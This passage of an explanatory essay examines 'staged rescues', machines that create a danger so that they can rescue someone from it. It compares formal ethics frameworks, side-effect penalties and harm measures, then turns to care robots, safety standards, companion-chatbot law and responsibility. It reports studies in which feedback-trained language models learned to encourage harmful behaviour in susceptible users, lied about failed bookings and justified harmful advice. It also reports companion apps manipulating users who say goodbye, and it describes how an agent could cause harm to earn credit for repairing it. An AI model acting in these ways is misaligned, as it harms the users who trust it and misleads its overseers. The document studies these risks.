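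They also formalise a deontological principle, which depends only on whether each action is bad in itself, and a utilitarian one, which requires the best final state the agent can reach.

A designer might count the man's death as bad, his survival as good, and dropping and catching the weight as neutral, and give the robot the goal of having the man alive at the end. The plan to drop the weight and catch it then satisfies all of these principles, because the final state contains no harm. If the designer also counts the crowd's enjoyment as good, the utilitarian principle forbids the robot to leave the weight on the shelf, because it could reach a better final state.

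The do-no-harm principle of Lindner and colleagues lets an agent cause a harm and undo it later, as they acknowledge, but forbids undoing a harm and then causing it again. A robot that lifted a weight off a trapped man and then put it back would break the principle, even though he ended up no worse off than he began.

The principle also forbids the robot to *plan* to drop the weight and let it land, because the man would have lived if the robot had skipped the drop. But Calvin's robot makes two separate plans instead. At T1 it plans to drop the weight and catch it, which is permissible. At T2, with the weight already falling, it makes a new plan to do nothing. Lindner and colleagues point out that an empty plan always satisfies do no harm, since there are no actions to skip. The robot can therefore kill the man by carrying out half of the first plan and then all of the second, which is Calvin's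 argument in formal terms. The Asimovian principle forbids the empty plan at T2, because catching the weight would avoid the death.

For cases where it matters how an outcome comes about, Lindner and colleagues suggest adding a fact that becomes true when harm occurs and then stays true. A successful staged rescue causes no such harm, so the designer would have to record the danger instead. If dropping the weight makes "the robot endangered the man" permanently true, and this fact has a small negative value, then the do-no-harm and Asimovian principles forbid the plan, because the robot could have left the weight alone.

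The test for instrumental harm is less dependable because its verdict can depend on how the designer describes the same show. The test counts a harm as a means if deleting that harm from the effects of the agent's actions would make the goal fail. Suppose the robot's goal is applause. If the designer writes that the crowd applauds when the robot has endangered the man, deleting the danger also removes the applause, so the test forbids the plan. If she instead writes that the crowd applauds when the robot catches a falling weight, the applause remains and the test permits the plan.

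Checking a plan can also take a long time. A plan with 20 actions has 2²⁰ combinations of actions to keep or skip, which is more than a million. Lindner and colleagues prove that checking whether a plan satisfies the do-no-harm principle is co-NP-complete, so no known method avoids this rapid growth in every case. This is partly because a plan's value needn't be the sum of its actions' values, according to *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023). For example, dropping the weight is deadly unless someone catches it, while the catch is worthless if nothing is falling.

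Few researchers have pursued the principle of doing no harm. Woodgate and Ajmeri (2022) reviewed 60 papers in *Principles for Macro Ethics of Sociotechnical Systems* and list only the one by Lindner and colleagues as applying it. One follow-up, *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans* (2020), describes how to explain the verdicts, for example that a plan is impermissible because lying is bad. An explanation of why the robot may drop the weight would at least show a designer that the test had covered only the final state.

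In *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017) consider more of what happens between an action and its final outcome. Their version adds up the value of the conditions an action starts and ends, at every moment up to a time horizon. It also forbids the agent to intend a bad effect at any of those moments. If the designer marks danger as bad, the robot may not drop the weight, because its plan requires the man to be in danger for about a second.

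A later version, in *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More* (2021), adds that if an action has bad effects, the agent must wish that the situation were different and that it didn't have to act. An ordinary rescuer meets this condition, and someone staging a rescue fails it at T1. But suppose the robot can catch the weight only by knocking the man over and breaking his wrist. A robot that wanted the emergency would fail the condition at T2 as well, so the rule would forbid it to save him. The paper also explains the condition as requiring the action to be unavoidable, which is a better wording because by T2 the man can't be saved without breaking his wrist.

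### Robots that simulate before they act

In *Towards an ethical robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) describe a robot they built that predicts the results of its actions. Its "consequence engine" runs alongside the controller and blocks actions with bad predicted results. According to Robohub, the engine can simulate about 30 possible next actions every half second.

*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) describes trials in which small robots played humans walking towards a hole, and another robot could save them by getting in their way. It always saved a single "human". With two, it saved at least one in about 58 per cent of runs and both in 9 per cent. The paper's suggested scale rates the danger to the human as 0 if they are safe, 4 for a collision and 10 for a fall into the hole. The robot picks the action that is least dangerous for the human,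 or gets on with its task if every action leaves the human equally safe.

At T2 such a robot would try to catch the weight, whoever had dropped it. At T1 the verdict depends on where the simulation stops and what the simulated robot does after letting go. The drop scores 0 if the simulation stops in mid-fall or includes the catch, but if it continues with the robot standing still, the man dies. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2018) evaluated a later robot's options by everyone's predicted final location. That measure would miss the danger to a man who survives a staged rescue, because he is still sitting at his bench afterwards.

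The half-second cycle is also a problem, because a weight released a metre above the man's head reaches it in about 0.45 seconds and could land between two decisions.

Dennis and colleagues rebuilt the experiment as a simulation on a five-by-five grid and checked every possible run. They couldn't prove that nobody falls into the hole, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the human. They did prove that a human never falls in if the robot believes that she is in danger and that it has a safe path to her. This guarantee is useful for ordinary rescue, but a robot that created the danger itself and made sure it had a clear path would also satisfy it.

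Winfield (2014), in *On internal models part 2*, wrote that the robot seemed to implement Asimov's First and Third Laws, but he didn't claim that an ethicist would accept it as ethical. Vanderelst and Winfield later showed that changing one line of code could turn a helpful robot into one that misled its partner. Engineers are still working on the First Law, and in April 2026 Glaser, Bodrova and Silver (2026) presented a device meant to protect robots against dual use, in which people turn them to harmful purposes, in *Concept and Prototype of an "Asimov Box" for Safeguarding Robots*. Such misuse is a different problem from a robot's own plan to endanger someone.

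### Penalties for side effects

Potential-based shaping can take away the profit from a staged rescue, but it adds no lasting penalty for harm. Some researchers have tried to supply one without listing everything that a robot shouldn't break. They penalise the robot for changing more than its task requires. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability*, measure a change by the options it removes. Let R(*s*, *x*) be how easily the agent can reach state *x* from state *s*, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the agent is in state *s* and the baseline for comparison is state *b*, the penalty is the average of

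max(R(*b*, *x*) − R(*s*, *x*), 0)

over all states *x*.

Suppose there are three states: the man is safe, the weight is falling, or the man is dead. Suppose also that the time it takes to move between them doesn't matter. While the man is alive, the robot can reach all three states, because it can still catch a falling weight. Once he is dead, it can no longer reach two of them, so his death carries a penalty of 2/3 compared with safety. The falling weight carries no penalty.

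The baseline for measuring side effects can be the starting state or the state that would have resulted if the agent had never acted. Krakovna and colleagues show that the second baseline can lead an agent to undo its own rescue. In their example, an agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it reaches the end and smashes. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counts as a side effect. The agent may then collect its reward and put the vase back on the belt, which they call offsetting. By the same logic, a robot that had saved a man from a weight dropped by someone else could have a reason to drop the weight on him afterwards.

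Their solution is a stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step. Once the vase is safe, doing nothing leaves it safe, so the agent has no reason to put it back. In a staged rescue, however, we want the robot to undo what it has done. The stepwise baseline removes its reason to do so, because doing nothing at T2 lets the weight land.

| Baseline | Drop | Catch | Let the weight land |
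|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state, or never having acted | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Stepwise | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stepwise, with a look ahead | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |

The last row includes a refinement for delayed effects, in which the agent simulates what would follow if it did nothing more. If the robot did nothing after dropping the weight, the man would die, so it is penalized for his death as soon as it lets go. That should deter it from dropping the weight. But if it drops the weight anyway, the penalty has already been applied and gives it no further reason to catch it. Krakovna and colleagues later described a household version of this problem in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020). An agent opens the front door to go out, and the wind will break a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it.

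Without the lookahead, the measure doesn't penalize the robot for dropping the weight, because the robot *could* catch it. The measure is possibilist because it depends on what the robot could do (*c*) and not on what it would do (*w*).

*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2020) penalises an agent for changing how well it could achieve a range of other goals, and it treats increases and decreases equally. Suppose that one of these goals is worth 40 if the man lives and 0 if he dies, and that the robot catches 99 weights in 100 when it tries. Dropping the weight lowers the value the robot could achieve from 40 to 39.6, a penalty of 0.4. Trying to catch it raises that value from 0 to 39.6, a penalty of 39.6. Before any scaling, the penalty for trying to rescue the man is therefore 99 times the penalty for endangering him. The robot's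 designers would have to reward the rescue separately, but that reward would make staging a rescue attractive.

### Measuring the harm

Average outcomes can hide harm. In *Counterfactual Harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) imagine a disease from which half of untreated patients recover. One treatment cures 60 per cent of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Another cures 80 per cent and kills the rest. Both treatments have an 80 per cent survival rate, but the second kills some people who would have recovered without it. Richens and colleagues therefore measure how much worse off each person is than they would have been under a default action. They count benefits separately, so a benefit to one patient can't hide a harm to another.

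*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) defines harm in terms of causation instead of a simple comparison. Roughly, an act harms someone if it causes a worse outcome than an alternative would have and leaves him below a default level of wellbeing. If a second robot was about to drop a weight on the man anyway, the first robot still harmed him under the causal definition, because its weight killed him, but not under the simple comparison, because he is no worse off than he would have been without it.

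The harms below are in years of life and assume that the man has 40 years left to live and the robot fails in 5.95 per cent of drops. The default for the comparative measure is to leave the weight on the shelf at T1 and stand still at T2. For the causal measure, the default is a life of normal length.

| Conduct | Comparative measure, expected harm | Causal measure, if the robot catches the weight | Causal measure, if it changes its mind |
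|---|---|---|---|
| The drop | 2.38 | 0 | 40 |
| What the robot does at T2 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| The whole policy | 2.38 | 0 | 40 |

The first column is 0.0595 × 40 except at T2, where the robot's default is to let the man die and it can do no worse. An attempted catch at T2 has an expected benefit of 39.6 years, though the policy as a whole has none. A designer could make catching the default, but then a passing robot would also count as harming the man if it did not catch a weight that somebody else had dropped. The causal measure already gives this result if the passing robot could have saved him. An assessment can distinguish the two robots only if it includes the drop.

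Richens and colleagues also propose that agents count harm more heavily. Suppose the designers value the show as much as three years of life, and the expected harm is 2.38 years. An agent that only adds up values drops the weight, because 3 − 2.38 is positive. An agent that subtracts the expected harm a second time doesn't, because 3 − 2.38 − 2.38 is negative. But a robot that never changes its plan has an expected harm of only 0.4 years, so it would still drop the weight unless it subtracted the harm more than 6.5 extra times.

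### Agents that repair their own damage

The frameworks above need a designer to list states, actions and values. Many newer agents are language models that operate ordinary computers, where nobody can write such a list. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines what these agents should do after causing harm.

The researchers first asked 20 people with programming skills to compare recovery plans, and drew eight criteria from the answers, including speed, likelihood of success, avoiding new harms and communication. Then 230 people used the criteria to compare 1,130 pairs of plans, and tended to prefer fast, narrowly targeted repairs to thorough ones. On the 130 pairs that two people rated, agreement was only slightly better than chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.15, where 1 is perfect agreement).

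Li and colleagues then built BackBench, a set of 50 tasks in which an agent on a Linux desktop has already done something harmful. In one, it has posted a spreadsheet of sensitive employee data in a public channel. A good recovery meant deleting the message, checking who still had access, sending the file to the right people and telling them about the mistake. The agent had 15 or 50 steps for each task.

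The base agent was Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model. Two other versions each generated ten recovery plans and picked one. One used a language model to choose by the eight criteria, and the other used a small model trained on the human judgements. Human judges compared the complete recoveries in pairs, and the results gave each version a chess-style rating. The version with the trained model scored 120 points more than the base agent, which means that judges would prefer its recovery to the base agent's about 67 per cent of the time. The version with the written criteria scored 75 points more than the base agent, or about 61 per cent.

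These results concern only T2. Every task starts with the harm already done, and the score depends on what happens afterward. This is reasonable for a test of repair skills, but it would be a bad reward for an agent that could also cause the damage, because the agent could post the spreadsheet to earn credit for deleting it. Li and colleagues warn that good recovery could weaken the incentive to invest in prevention, and they present recovery as an addition to other safeguards.

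There seems to be no published experiment on whether language models approve of staged rescues or choose to stage them. A good experiment would reward an agent for fixing a problem and give it an easy way to cause the problem unobserved. Researchers could then compare how often the problem arose with and without the reward. They would also need to distinguish deliberate damage from accidental damage, since an agent that breaks things by accident and repairs them well would get a similar score.

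Except where noted, the table below gives the main frameworks' verdicts when the designer has marked the man's death, but not danger, as bad.

| Framework | What it examines | May the robot drop the weight, planning to catch it? | Must it catch the weight at T2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Law without the inaction clause | Single acts | Yes | No |
| Full First Law | Acts and failures to act | Yes, unless risk counts as harm | Yes |
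| Dont-disturb, applied to danger | The state after every action | No | No |
| Restore, applied to danger | The final state | Yes | Yes, unless the goal conflicts or a new command arrives |
| Do no harm | The final state, with and without each action | Yes | No |
| Asimovian principle | The final state and its alternatives | Yes | Yes |
| Do no harm, with a lasting record of danger | The final state and that record | No | No |
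| Double effect over time, with danger marked as bad | Effects and intentions at each moment | No | No, because it tests only actions |
| Consequence engine | Simulated outcomes | Depends on the simulation | Yes |
| Stepwise reachability, with a look ahead | Options lost at each step | Only if the reward exceeds the penalty | No |
| Attainable utility | Changes in what the robot could achieve | Yes, for a small penalty | No, and it penalises the catch |
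| Comparative harm, with inaction as the default | Expected harm | Only if the gain outweighs it | No |
| Causal harm, with a normal life as the default | Harm caused | Only if the gain outweighs it | Yes, to avoid doing harm |
| Harm recovery score | Everything after the harm | No verdict | Yes, if it extends to dangers |

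## What protects vulnerable people from dangers that a machine itself creates?

The man at the workbench could jump aside, refuse to sit there again or complain to the factory. A frail patient in the arms of a care robot may not be able to do any of this. She may not understand what the robot is doing well enough to consent to it, or even notice that it has put her in danger. She can't save herself if the rescue fails. Even if it succeeds, she may be unable to tell anyone what happened, and she will need the same robot again tomorrow.

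### Duties to people who depend on us

In *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985), the philosopher Robert Goodin argues that this kind of dependence creates duties by itself. He holds that people are always vulnerable to someone in particular and to some particular threat. We must protect the interests of those who are especially vulnerable to our actions and choices, and the more we can affect them, the more we owe them. *Why Bioethics Needs a Concept of Vulnerability* (Rogers, Mackenzie and Dodds, 2012) explains that, in Goodin's view, we can have these duties without choosing them. A parent has them because a child's welfare depends so heavily on what the parent does.

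A patient whom a robot is holding halfway between her bed and a chair is far more vulnerable to the robot than to a nurse down the corridor. Under Goodin's principle, the robot therefore has a strong duty to protect her or, if a robot can't have duties, the people who put it there do. The principle is also a reason not to loosen the hold, since doing so exposes her to harm without serving her interests. Goodin thinks exploitation is easiest when one party controls something that the other needs and can't get elsewhere, as the robot does here, because only its arms keep her from falling.

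Goodin also claims that how someone came to be vulnerable doesn't matter. If so, a robot that has let a patient slip and a nurse who happens to be nearby have the same duty to catch the patient, as long as both can. Rogers and colleagues side with the philosopher Eva Kittay, who thinks the history matters. The poisoned teapot case supports them, since most people think the poisoner should warn her own victim before saving two strangers. But Goodin's view is useful in an emergency, because a nurse who follows it won't wait to find out whose fault the fall was.

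Rogers and colleagues distinguish three overlapping kinds of vulnerability. Inherent vulnerability comes from having a body and needing other people, and situational vulnerability comes from circumstances such as losing one's home in a flood. In the University of Edinburgh's *Vulnerability Part 1 with Wendy Rogers* (2021), Rogers remarks that all people bleed, but some are much more likely to get cut. Pathogenic vulnerability comes from abusive or unjust relationships, or from a response meant to help that makes things worse. For example, people with cognitive disabilities need carers, which exposes them to sexual abuse by those carers.

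A patient whose care robot stages a rescue is vulnerable in this pathogenic way. The robot holds her because she can't stand, and it can endanger her only because it is holding her. Children whose carers make them ill, as in factitious disorder imposed on another, are vulnerable in the same way.

This doesn't mean we should protect vulnerable people from every risk. Rogers and colleagues criticise Goodin for saying too little about autonomy and describe how research ethics went wrong by labelling whole groups as vulnerable. Committees that excluded pregnant women and old people from trials left doctors with less evidence on how to treat these groups. A rule that no robot may ever loosen its hold on anyone over 80 would similarly harm patients of that age who are trying to learn to walk again.

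### A robot that loosens its hold

Suppose a robot carries an 84-year-old woman with brittle bones from her bed to a chair every morning. Halfway across, it lets her fall freely for a fifth of a second and then catches her. She drops about 20 centimetres and is moving at nearly two metres per second when the robot's arms close. If they stop her over another 10 centimetres, they press on her with an average force of three times her weight. That might crack a rib even if the robot catches her perfectly.

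Suppose the robot misses one catch in 1,000. Over a year of daily transfers, the chance of at least one miss is 1 − 0.999³⁶⁵, or about 31 per cent. A healthy volunteer who fell to the floor from that height would probably only be bruised, but this patient could break a hip and never walk again, so the same failure rate is a much larger risk for her.

The robot may be practising how to catch a patient, or showing the ward manager that it can. Both aims have some value, since nobody should have to rely on a robot that has never caught anyone. But the robot could do both with a weighted dummy or a healthy volunteer in a harness. Like the father with the greased ladder, it therefore has no good reason to endanger the patient.

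A physiotherapist may let go of a patient who has agreed to it so that she can recover her balance herself, much as a swimming teacher lets go of a pupil. A robot could do the same, with a harness to limit the fall. If the patient has dementia and can't agree, someone else has to decide on her behalf and for her benefit, which rules out using her for practice.

A successful catch can also have lasting effects. The patient may think that she slipped and become afraid of falling. Older people with this fear often move less, which weakens them and makes a fall more likely. So the robot could make her more dependent on it even if it never injures her.

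### What the safety standards require

The main international standard is ISO 13482. The published edition is still *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014), but a replacement, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, had reached the approval phase by June 2026. The 2014 edition covers robots that help people move about, but not those that count as medical devices, so it might apply to a lifting robot in a private home but not to a similar one in a hospital.

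Manufacturers who follow the standard must search each design for hazards, considering the possible results of wrong decisions by the robot and differences in users' knowledge, experience and physical condition. They must also consider movements that are normal for the robot but unexpected for the person. A planned drop is clearly one of these, even though it isn't obviously a wrong decision by the robot's own measure of success.

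Under the standard, the manufacturer must make the design as safe as it can, add protective measures, and then show that the remaining risk is acceptable. The obvious safe design is for the robot to keep holding the patient, so a manufacturer that deliberately programmed the drop would find that choice hard to justify, even if the robot nearly always made the catch. In this respect the standard is stricter than tests that consider only the final state of an action plan.

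The ISO standard offers less protection against a drop that nobody programmed. A robot rewarded for preventing falls might learn to cause them after the manufacturer has finished its assessment. ISO warns that its list of typical hazards isn't complete, but a manufacturer can only assess a hazard that someone has thought of. The 2014 edition also acknowledges that there was no full, internationally recognised set of pain and injury limits for impacts, and it leaves separate figures for children, elderly people and pregnant women to future editions. An engineer testing how a robot catches an 84-year-old would therefore have no agreed limit on how hard its arms may close.

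Tests can measure part of the danger. BSI's *Robotics application of ISO 13482 safety related test methods* includes tests of how reliable a robot's autonomous decisions and actions are. These tests could measure *c* with a dummy, but they would reveal *w* only if they included the conditions in which the robot would choose not to make the catch.

Compliance is also voluntary, as the British Standards Institution (BSI) guide *Robots at your service* explains, although a court could use the standard as a benchmark of good practice after a serious incident. The guide notes that the standard doesn't cover ethical issues. BSI covers those in a separate document, BS 8611.

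According to *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020), BS 8611 was almost certainly the first explicitly ethical standard in robotics. The 2016 edition listed 20 ethical hazards, grouped as societal, commercial and financial, environmental, or related to the robot's application. StandICT.eu's *Robots and robotic devices* explains that the scope is broad because most physical hazards also cause fear and stress. BSI (2023) revised the guide to help users identify ethical risks better, and it still includes psychological and social hazards. So under BS 8611 the patient's fright is a hazard even if the robot catches her gently every time. But the standard only advises designers on how to assess and reduce such risks, and doesn't forbid anything.

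*ARC* (2026) argues that ISO's robot standards miss what matters most about autonomous machines, because they evaluate physical behaviour, such as collision forces and emergency stops, but not whether a robot can recognise when it should decline to act. This is a little unfair to ISO 13482, which requires manufacturers to consider bad decisions by the robot. Still, a robot could pass every test of its grip without being able to tell that a patient is not a suitable subject for practice.

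*Embodied AI* (2025) recommends that future standards require robots to carry a "black box" that records their sensor data and, if possible, their reasoning in the minutes before an adverse event. To help detect staged rescues, the recorder would also have to save the minutes before every near miss, because a successful catch doesn't usually count as an adverse event. Someone other than the manufacturer could compare a patient's near falls with her history. If she almost fell twice a year with human carers but almost falls every week with the robot, the robot's grip needs investigating.

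### Models that single out susceptible users

A machine can also put someone in emotional danger, perhaps with words alone. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when developers train a language model to please its users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. Other language models simulated the users and rated its replies. In each round, the researchers trained the model towards the best-rated replies and away from the worst-rated ones.

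In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about a harmful temptation, such as taking drugs, and rated it highly if it encouraged them. Within a few rounds the model was doing so, and it went on to encourage theft and violence. The researchers then made only some users susceptible, with background details implying that they were gullible or relied too much on the chatbot. The other users seemed independent and gave sensible ratings. Even when just 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and to treat the rest properly.

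This targeting makes the problem hard to detect. The model trained with 2 per cent susceptible users scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Adding safety examples to the training did little to reduce harmful replies, even when those examples made up three quarters of the data. Using another language model to filter out harmful conversations sometimes helped and sometimes made matters worse. In a travel-booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from lying that a failed booking had gone through, but the chatbot then learned to talk users out of booking.

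No real person took part, so the experiment can't show how many people would reward a chatbot for encouraging them to take drugs. Williams and colleagues argue that a small minority would be enough, and their 2 per cent result supports this, at least for simulated users. They also got similar behaviour from Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

The study doesn't show a model causing distress in order to relieve it. In the therapy setting, each conversation ended after a single reply, so the model had no chance to comfort a user it had upset. The other settings had at most two replies, and when the researchers tried conversations of up to ten steps, the training became unstable. A developer who managed to train a chatbot over long conversations, and rewarded it whenever users felt better, would create an incentive, absent from this study, to upset users and then comfort them.

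We also couldn't rely on such a chatbot's explanations of its behavior. When the researchers let a trained model write out its reasoning before it replied, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user's well-being. A care robot with similar training might report that it had loosened its hold to build the patient's confidence.

### Chatbots that answer a goodbye

Companion apps let people chat with an artificial friend or partner, and many earn more the longer their users stay. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how six of these apps respond when a user says goodbye. A language model played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion and then said it was leaving. The researchers ran this test 200 times for each app and judged whether each reply to the goodbye was manipulative.

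Five of the apps produced manipulative replies in 37.4 per cent of 1,000 cases, with rates ranging from 13.5 per cent for Chai to 59 per cent for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which aims to improve its users' well-being, produced none, so artificial companions can be made without this behaviour. The test used new accounts or conversations, so the apps were not responding to anything they had learned about a lonely or troubled user.

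De Freitas and colleagues then ran an experiment with 1,161 American adults. Each talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes, said goodbye as instructed and received one of six replies. They could leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average number of further messages | Average extra seconds |
|---|---|---|
| A friendly farewell | 0.23 | 16 |
| A hint that the chatbot has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 |
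| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 |
| A complaint that the user hasn't answered | 1.46 | 55 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 43 |
| A plea that the chatbot needs the user | 0.93 | 42 |

Every manipulative reply kept people in the conversation longer than the friendly farewell. The hint worked mainly by making them curious, and anger led some people to send more messages, often to object. Guilt didn't explain the effect, though it might after months with the same companion. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, about three quarters of the users repeated that they wanted to leave.

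The plea is closer to a sham rescue with the roles reversed, since the chatbot appears to be in distress and the user can save it by staying. The hint follows the two steps of a staged rescue by creating unease that the next message can remove, but a minute of curiosity is hardly a danger. The researchers asked people how they had felt right after the reply, but didn't measure whether continuing the conversation made them feel better. To show that a chatbot causes distress in order to relieve it, researchers would need to measure users' distress before its message, after it, and again once they had stayed. They would also need to show that the chatbot upsets people more when it gains from comforting them.

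Companies have some commercial reason to avoid these tactics. In a further experiment, the same replies made people more inclined to quit the app and speak badly of it. That may restrain a company whose customers can easily leave, but people who depend on a companion are the least likely to leave.

### What the law reaches

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(b) of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban applies only if the system is meant to materially distort the person's behaviour, or has that effect, in a way that "causes or is reasonably likely to cause" significant harm to them or someone else. Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

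A regulator needn't wait for an injury, because likely harm is enough, or prove what the system was for, because its effect is enough. But the ban fits a staged rescue badly, because a robot that drops a patient acts on her body and doesn't change her behaviour, at least at first. If repeated frights led her to give up walking, a regulator could argue that the robot had distorted her behaviour and was likely to harm her. A single drop with a reliable catch would almost certainly fall outside the ban. So would a chatbot that upset a lonely user for ten minutes and then comforted him, unless it did so often enough for the harm to build up. Loneliness isn't on the ban's list of vulnerabilities, so the regulator might have to connect it to his age or social situation.

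California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026 and focuses on disclosure and crises. Operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. They must also have a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, which must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break.

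The duty to refer someone to a crisis service applies at T2, whoever caused the despair. It would protect a user whose chatbot had driven him to thoughts of suicide, but it gives the operator little reason to prevent milder distress. An earlier version of the bill would have required operators to take reasonable steps to prevent chatbots from keeping people engaged with rewards at unpredictable intervals, but legislators removed this requirement before passing the bill. Only someone who has suffered an actual injury from a violation can sue, for damages of at least $1,000 per violation. A chatbot that frightens an adult user about his health and then reassures him would probably break none of these rules.

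China's rules on human-like AI services took effect in July 2026. The draft its internet regulator published in December 2025 went considerably further than the European and Californian laws. It prohibited providers from damaging users' mental health through emotional manipulation, using emotional traps to lead them into unreasonable decisions, or making psychological control or dependence a design goal. It also required providers to offer an easy way to exit and to stop the service promptly when a user asked to leave.

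Under that wording, a provider breaks the rule on leaving if its companion pleads with a departing user, even if the user comes to no harm. A companion that repeatedly upsets people so that they turn to it for comfort would also seem to break the ban on designing for dependence, but the regulator would have to show that the provider designed it to do this. The draft covered services that simulate a human personality and interact emotionally with users, so it would not apply to a lifting robot that never speaks. A patient whom such a robot drops and catches every morning would have to rely on the safety standards and ordinary injury law.

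## Who is responsible for a danger that a machine created?

Suppose the robot that drops and catches its patient every morning misses one day, and she breaks a hip. When her family asks who is responsible, they may be asking what caused the fall, which was the robot, or who deserves blame for it. Or they may want to know who will pay for her treatment and prevent another fall. That person needn't be to blame, since an employer often has to pay for an injury that a careless employee caused.

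Even if Calvin is right that a robot cannot be blamed, a company that supplies one may still owe money to the people the robot hurts.

Tolmeijer and colleagues describe a similar distinction drawn by the philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders. An agent is morally accountable for something good or bad if it was the source, but morally responsible only if it also had the right intentional states, such as meaning to do it. On this view we could hold the robot accountable, and retrain it or switch it off, without deciding whether it deserves anyone's resentment.

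### Could the robot deserve blame?

A person normally deserves blame for a harm only if he controlled what he did, knew or should have known what might follow, and could understand the moral reasons against it. We excuse a man whose arm jerks during a seizure, and a toddler who drops a toy on the baby. Kenneth Himma's similar definition of a moral agent, which also appears in the survey by Tolmeijer and colleagues, requires the ability to choose freely, deliberate about what one ought to do, and apply moral rules correctly in clear cases. Himma thinks these abilities require consciousness, which current machines don't seem to have.

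Knowledge is the easiest condition for the robot to meet, because it can log every catch and may know its own failure rate better than most people know theirs. Whether it has control depends on how strictly we define it. Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, treats any action that results from the correct operation of a machine's program as under its control. This standard distinguishes a decision not to catch someone from a jammed joint, but it would also mean that a thermostat controls the heating. Understanding is the hardest condition to meet, since a robot could follow a rule against dropping people without grasping why being dropped matters to them.

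In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) denies that language models are morally responsible. He argues that a responsible agent makes commitments and owns its actions, while a model only maps inputs to probabilities of outputs, and picking an output at random from those probabilities is not a choice. If he is right, we have described one of our robots too generously. A random draw determines whether it reaches for the weight, so it doesn't change its mind, and its 5 per cent rate of not trying is a defect, like a worn joint. The possibilist could then no longer ignore that 5 per cent on the grounds that the agent can avoid it.

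Randomness alone can't settle the matter, though. People's nerve cells are noisy too, and we don't conclude that people never choose. Keshet's argument therefore depends mostly on his claim that a person can commit to a decision and answer for it afterwards in a way that a model can't.

Other philosophers hold that a machine could be a moral agent if its workings were complex enough to support rationality, interaction and moral judgement. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) describes both camps and objects to their shared assumption that agency depends on properties inside the system. It treats agency as a standing that people confer within their own practices. Companies may be a helpful comparison, because we sue them and expect them to apologise even though they aren't conscious. But a company has money to lose and managers who can feel ashamed, so it would be odd to give the same standing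 to a robot that has neither.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that current models can answer moral questions from several incompatible standpoints instead of a stable one, and it treats such failures as a reason not to credit models with robust moral competence. It would be hard to accuse a robot of betraying its principles if it condemned dropping patients one day and defended it the next.

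Passamonti (2024), in *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, argues that nobody can guarantee that a machine that learned its moral principles from data will always reach a decision, because no general method can tell whether a program will finish running. Passamonti concludes that such a machine isn't a moral agent. This standard seems too strict, because nobody can guarantee that a person will always reach a decision either. A designer could also add a timer that makes the robot attempt the catch if it hasn't reached a decision after a tenth of a second.

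In a collection of replies, *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), Susan and Michael Anderson, who build ethical machines, write that machines lack the qualities that make humans morally responsible. They think this is a good thing, partly because they want the blame for a machine's conduct to go to its designers and builders. However, designers and builders may not always deserve that blame.

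### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that sometimes nobody is responsible for what a machine does. We hold manufacturers and operators responsible for a machine because they can control it and predict what it will do. A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory follows rules that nobody wrote and perhaps nobody can read. Matthias thought it would be unjust to blame people for behaviour they couldn't have predicted or prevented, and he called the result a responsibility gap.

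Robert Sparrow made a related argument in 2007 about an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. Its programmers may have warned that it could choose the wrong targets, and the more autonomous it is, the less they determine what it chooses. The officer who sent it doesn't control its choice of target. Sparrow thought no one could punish the weapon itself, because it can't suffer. He concluded that armies shouldn't use such weapons, because someone must be answerable for deaths in war and here no one would be.

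The usual reply is that releasing an unpredictable machine is itself a choice. A man who lets a tiger loose in a school can't say which child it will bite, but he is still to blame when it bites one. Likewise, a developer who knows she can't predict her robot's behavior knows she is risking other people's lives. This reply is convincing when the risk was unreasonable, but weaker when the developer tested carefully and released a very useful machine with a tiny remaining risk. If that machine hurts someone, perhaps nobody deserves blame, as when a good vaccine has a rare side effect, and the injured person needs compensation.

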